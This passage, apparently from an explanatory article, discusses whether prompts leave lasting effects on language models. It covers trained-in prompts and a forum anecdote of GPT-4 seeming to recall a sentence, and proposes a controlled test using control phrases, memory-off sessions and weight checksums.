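| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% |

The improvement persisted without the prompt. Producing it required access to the model's weights and 50 training steps with 128 examples each. A user who pasted the same prompt into a chat 6,400 times would supply as many copies, but this would not update the weights.

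The trained models also did better than models that had the prompt in their context, so training must have done more than store the prompt's effect. It may have adapted the models to medical questions in general, but these scores don't show how much of the gain came from that.

Even after a model has been trained to behave as if a prompt were present, putting the prompt back in the context can change its outputs. *When Context Returns* (2026) argues that if a model has fully absorbed a prompt, supplying it again should make no difference. The researchers tested 14 combinations of model and task. In some, the prompt still helped, so the model had absorbed it only partly. In others, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and turned correct answers into wrong ones. A developer who repeats a trained-in instruction as a precaution may therefore make the model's outputs worse.

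### A test for lasting change

Some users have tried to test whether anything persists between conversations. In *Implicit Memory without Memory*, a forum user named Nicholas gave GPT-4 the sentence "I leave my keys on the stone, near the lake." The next day, in a new conversation, Nicholas asked, "What remains from what I left you?" The reply mentioned calm, a stone, an object left behind and perhaps a lake.

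The match is striking, but it is a single reply with nothing to compare it to. A wistful question about something left behind might often produce stones and lakes. To find out, Nicholas would have needed to ask the same question many times in sessions that came after repeating a different sentence, or none. Nicholas reports using no memory or tools, but readers can't check the account's settings.

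A better test needs a phrase that the model is unlikely to produce by chance, and a control phrase that is just as unlikely:

1. Choose an odd opening, such as "The copper heron keeps the", and two possible endings, such as "ledger" and "almanac". Toss a coin to decide which ending to repeat. The other is the control.
2. Before repeating anything, ask for a one-word completion of the opening in 300 fresh sessions, and count both endings.
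3. In a separate conversation, repeat the full sentence with the chosen ending as many times as you like. Ask for the completion there too, to confirm that the phrase has an effect while it is in the context.
4. Close that conversation and ask for the completion in another 300 fresh sessions, with the same wording, settings and model version.

Memory has to be off throughout. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat can still use existing memories and custom instructions unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. The user can't change this setting afterwards. An API that lets the user specify an exact model version is better still, because a chat service may switch models between the two rounds.

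If $r$ is the share of replies with the repeated ending and $c$ the share with the control ending, the estimated lasting effect is

$$(r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}) - (c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the control removes changes that affect both endings equally, such as a general shift towards unusual words. Suppose "ledger" goes from 2 replies in 300 to 3, while "almanac" goes from 1 to 3. The estimate is then slightly below zero, which is well within chance. If an ending never appears in 300 replies, its true rate is probably below 1%, so the test can rule out a large effect but not a tiny one.

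Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can do a stricter version of this test. They can compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to see whether the weight files have changed. The probability of "ledger" after the same opening in a fresh context should also be the same before and after the repetition, apart from rounding.

If the repeated ending does become more common in the fresh sessions, the first things to check are hidden instructions, memory settings and a change of model version. Running the test again with memory on also helps, because an effect that appears only then has come through saved text.

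Testing a persona takes one more precaution, because a codeword can produce a familiar style without any stored history. Before the first conversation ends, the user could give the persona a randomly chosen private detail, such as the name of a childhood street, and write down a second street name as a control. The codeword must not contain or hint at either name. If fresh, unpersonalised sessions with the codeword produced the first name clearly more often than the second, the name would have to be coming from something other than the codeword.
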